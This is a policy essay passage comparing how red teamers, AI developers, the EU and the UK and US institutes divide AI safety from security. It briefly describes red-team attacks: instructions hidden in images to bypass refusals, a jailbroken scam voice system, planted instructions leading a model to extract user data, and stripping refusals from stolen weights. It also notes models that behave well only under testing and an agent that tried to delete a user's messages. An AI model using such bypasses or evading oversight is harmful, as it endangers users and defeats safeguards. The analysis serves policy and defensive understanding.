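The difference between safety and security also affects whether testers risk legal trouble. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer seek criminal charges against good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. That year HackerOne also introduced its Gold Standard Safe Harbor, a statement in which a company authorises good-faith research on its systems and promises not to sue. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the statement protects people testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability".

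Someone testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may not be looking for a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the Justice Department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

Companies' terms of service are another obstacle. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models, the large models that others build products on, offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Leading companies' terms prohibited outside safety research, so a researcher who jailbroke a model to study its dangers risked a ban or a lawsuit. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, add that bans on reverse engineering and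 automatic data collection can also deter researchers when interpreted broadly.

On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) announced a separate safe harbor for AI research. It covers tests of model behaviour, unintended outputs, safety bypasses and robustness, so a tester who elicits a harmful answer no longer has to argue that the answer is a security vulnerability. Companies that adopt it promise to refrain from legal action, make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party pursues a claim over authorised work.

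HackerOne turns on the older safe harbor by default for new programmes, but companies must opt in to the AI safe harbor. It covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. A shop whose chatbot runs on another company's model could presumably authorise tests of the chatbot, but it couldn't waive the model developer's terms.

The largest developers have mostly kept control of outside testing. OpenAI selects its own network of red teamers, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith security research as testing done solely to identify a reportable vulnerability, so it is unclear whether the policy covers someone looking for harmful answers.

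## How researchers, AI companies and governments use the two words

Microsoft's AI red team looks for safety and security failures in the same exercises. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the more than 80 exercises the team had run by October 2024. For each one, they record whom the testers imitate, such as a scammer or an ordinary customer, and separately what damage could result. They classify each failure as a safety or security failure based on that damage.

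Security damage includes stolen or altered data and stolen passwords. The team also counts attacks on the model itself, such as prompt injection. Safety damage comes from illegal or harmful content, such as hate speech and child abuse material.

Deliberate misuse can therefore cause either a safety problem or a security problem. In one exercise, testers wrote malicious instructions across an image and gave it to a model that reads both pictures and text. The model usually refused such requests in plain text but often complied when they were in the picture, so the attack caused a safety problem. In another exercise, the testers found a security problem that did not involve the AI model. An outdated video component could let an attacker reach a product's internal resources.

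The testers also pose as users who mean no harm. They held long conversations with a chatbot as a user in distress. They also asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without mentioning gender, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the results by hand to see which gender the model drew in each job.

Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is "probably worse" when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it. They don't say why, but the content is presumably more likely to hurt someone who never asked for it. They also complain that most safety research assumes an adversary and so overlooks these accidents.

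All this is close to Prins's direction criterion, since it depends on the damage and not on anyone's motives. Microsoft's written definition of safety is narrower than his because it mentions only content, but its testers go further. They jailbroke a model, connected it to speech software and built a system that could talk people into a scam, and they listed the victim's financial loss as the impact.

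### Where misuse goes

In a 2023 article on the chatbot contest at DEF CON, CSET defined AI safety as "reducing harm caused by misuse or malfunction" and AI security as "defending systems against malicious actors". These definitions overlap if taken literally, since a criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot is a malicious actor misusing it. The article's examples are clearer. Persuading a chatbot to ignore its guardrails belongs mainly to safety, while stealing a model, poisoning its training data or extracting private data through a plug-in belongs to security. Prins's criterion would classify these examples in much the same way.

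CSET was worried that people had begun to use "red teaming" to mean typing prompts into a chatbot, which left security out.

Rescorla, writing for policymakers in July 2026, distinguishes safety from security by intent, as Lin, Sun and Shroff do. He calls a failure a safety issue when no party is malicious and a security issue when at least one is. He describes this usage as conventional but not universal. He counts a Meta employee's AI agent that tried to delete all her messages as a safety case, and jailbreaks as security cases.

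He admits that the line is "somewhat blurry". Models sometimes refuse innocent requests, so innocent users learn to pressure them with pleas such as "I will get fired if you don't help".

Rescorla's security category also includes malicious model providers, whom Prins doesn't discuss. A provider can build a model to give false answers or hide true ones. Prins's criterion would make this a safety problem, because the harm goes from the model to the people who rely on its answers. Classifying such cases by motive is hard. Rescorla gives the example of some Chinese models that refuse to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Their designers may see this as filtering undesirable content, while historians see it as censorship. Prins's criterion doesn't depend on motive, but someone still has to decide whether the refusal is harmful.

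HackerOne's usage had shifted by 2026. In *Secure AI Infrastructure*, HackerOne's submission to the UK government dated 27 February 2026, Ilona Cohen listed jailbreaks and "safety guardrail bypass" among the vulnerabilities that AI systems introduce. She wrote that AI can also cause "non-security harms", including discrimination and "safety failures".

A chatbot that produces racist abuse after a jailbreak seems to belong in both lists. Cohen could reply that the bypass is the vulnerability and the abuse is the harm, which is roughly how Qi and colleagues treat guardrails, but she doesn't say this explicitly. Her wording also makes safety one item in a category for everything that isn't security, whereas Prins and Tang treat the two as equals. This may be partly because Cohen was writing for officials whose job is security, in response to their call for information about secure infrastructure.

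### Developers that fear their own models

Companies that train the most capable models have to consider what anyone could do with a model, as well as whether a particular product works properly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied safeguards to a model's abilities, and in May 2025 the company applied a stricter tier of safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The tier's deployment standard limited the help users could get, mainly with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its security standard made the model's weights harder to steal.

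The two parts match Prins's distinction well. The deployment standard protects the world from the model, and the security standard keeps the model from being stolen. Measures against a user who asks for help with a weapon protect the world, so Prins would call them safety, even though the user is misusing the model on purpose.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divided the work differently, into safeguards against malicious users, safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers don't want) and security controls. Anthropic's policy also required the company to explain how it was reducing the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher there.

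Prins's examples concern products, such as a chatbot that insults a customer or misstates a refund policy. None of them involves a disobedient model, though his definition covers one. His practical advice, which includes a code of conduct and a map of entry points, is little help against a model that behaves well only while people are testing it.

Defending against a misaligned model also resembles security work. Rescorla says the current best practice for agents is to assume that the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do, and he recommends this whether or not there is an attacker. An engineer who restricts an agent's access to files is using a security method for what Prins would call a safety purpose.

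### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses both words and sets separate duties for each. Developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm must test the models, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on.

The code of practice that accompanies these rules, published in July 2025, contains a chapter called "Safety and Security" with a separate commitment for each. Safety mitigations include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and training it to refuse certain requests. Security mitigations protect the model from theft and from unauthorised access or release.

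The code requires safety mitigations to withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Resistance to jailbreaks is so a safety requirement in Europe, and the code divides safety from security in nearly the same way as Prins.

### Two institutes change their names

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, a mission that could cover almost anything. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

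According to the UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

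"Security" here means the security of the country and its people. In nearly all of the government's examples, someone uses AI to hurt the public. Prins would call these safety problems, because the harm goes from the AI system to the outside world. The institute's new name fits the intent criterion better, because terrorists and fraudsters act on purpose.

It doesn't fit perfectly, though, because a model could escape its overseers without any human criminal being involved. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might also come "from the models themselves". The research agenda that followed in May made alignment and control one of its three priorities, according to techUK (2025), a trade association. The UK AI Security Institute still lists both among its research areas, next to cyber misuse and safeguards.

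Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. If so, the new name ended little existing research, but it did make the exclusion of bias official. Kyle's letter assigned work on bias to other programmes in his department, including a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. One critic, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, still saw a pivot away from safety towards national security, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*.

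The American institute dropped "safety" from its name on 3 June 2025 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

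The centre's list of duties nevertheless uses "security" repeatedly, in two senses. One duty is to improve "the security of AI systems", which is Prins's sense. Another is to test for abilities that "may pose risks to national security", such as help with cyber-attacks or chemical weapons, which is safety in Prins's terms. The centre would also look for backdoors in foreign AI systems. Both words could apply here, because a backdoor breaks a system's integrity and can harm its users.

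Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) called the renaming a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported the view that the core mission had continued under a new name.

The centre's testing record suggests continuity. The centre stayed within NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* reports that a group of agencies testing AI for national-security risks kept expanding under CAISI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to test models before release. The centre's diplomatic duties support Carvao's view better, because they include guarding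 against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

*What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre then changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

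ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, still used the old word, "safety", in its headline. It found that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. These facts probably affect what the centre can test more than any of its three names does.

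The table compares these usages with Prins's.

| | What counts as safety | What counts as security | Where deliberate misuse by users goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prins and Tang, 2025 | Protecting the world from the AI system | Protecting the AI system from the world | Safety, if the harm is outside the system |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Illegal or harmful content | Stolen or altered data, attacks on the model | Either, depending on the damage |
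| CSET | Harm from misuse or malfunction | Defence against malicious actors | Safety |
| Rescorla | Failures where nobody is malicious | Failures where somebody is | Security |
| HackerOne, 2026 | One of several "non-security harms" | Vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks | Security for the bypass, unclear for the output |
| EU code of practice | Limits on dangerous behaviour, including under attack | Protection from theft and unauthorised access | Safety |
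| UK government | No separate definition | Serious threats to the country and its citizens | Security |

### One programme or two

Separate words help assign work to the people who can do it. After visiting DEF CON again, CSET (2024) concluded that testing a model through prompts and attacking the software around it require different expertise and test environments. Neither can replace the other, because they assess different things.

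Microsoft's cases support this. A software engineer could fix the outdated video component by updating it and cutting it off from the network. But the red team sought help from specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine to judge how a chatbot should answer someone who talks about self-harm.

Separating safety from security only works if somebody takes on each part. When the UK institute set bias aside, work on it was left to programmes that had separate budgets and received less attention. A company that gives safety to its legal department and security to its engineers similarly risks neglecting any problem that neither group considers its own.

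Separate safety and security programmes can also miss failures that involve both. In one of Microsoft's exercises, testers used prompts in a less common language to discover a product's internal functions. They then planted hidden instructions that made the model write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Testers might have missed this attack if they had examined only the model's answers and stopped at some odd replies, or examined only the software and never sent the prompts.

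Stolen weights are the most serious case. A thief who copies a company's weights can run them elsewhere without the company's filters. The model's trained refusals are part of the weights, but Rescorla explains that further training can remove them with little loss of ability, as people have already done with open-weight models. The company can't recall the copy. By Prins's distinction, the theft is a security failure, and it undoes the company's safety work on that model for anyone the thief shares it with.

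How much the theft of a model matters depends on what the thief could have downloaded for free. Rescorla thinks open models are already capable enough for many attackers, though somewhat behind the best closed ones. Stealing a mediocre model would therefore add little danger, but stealing a leading one would give criminals abilities they couldn't otherwise get. By the same reasoning, the EU code exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is publicly available for download.

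These objections apply to having two teams that each plan only for their own kind of failure, not to having two words. Bullwinkel and colleagues start from a possible harm and work backwards through the ways an adversary could cause it. A team that did this for a criminal obtaining weapon instructions would have to plan for both jailbreaks and stolen weights.
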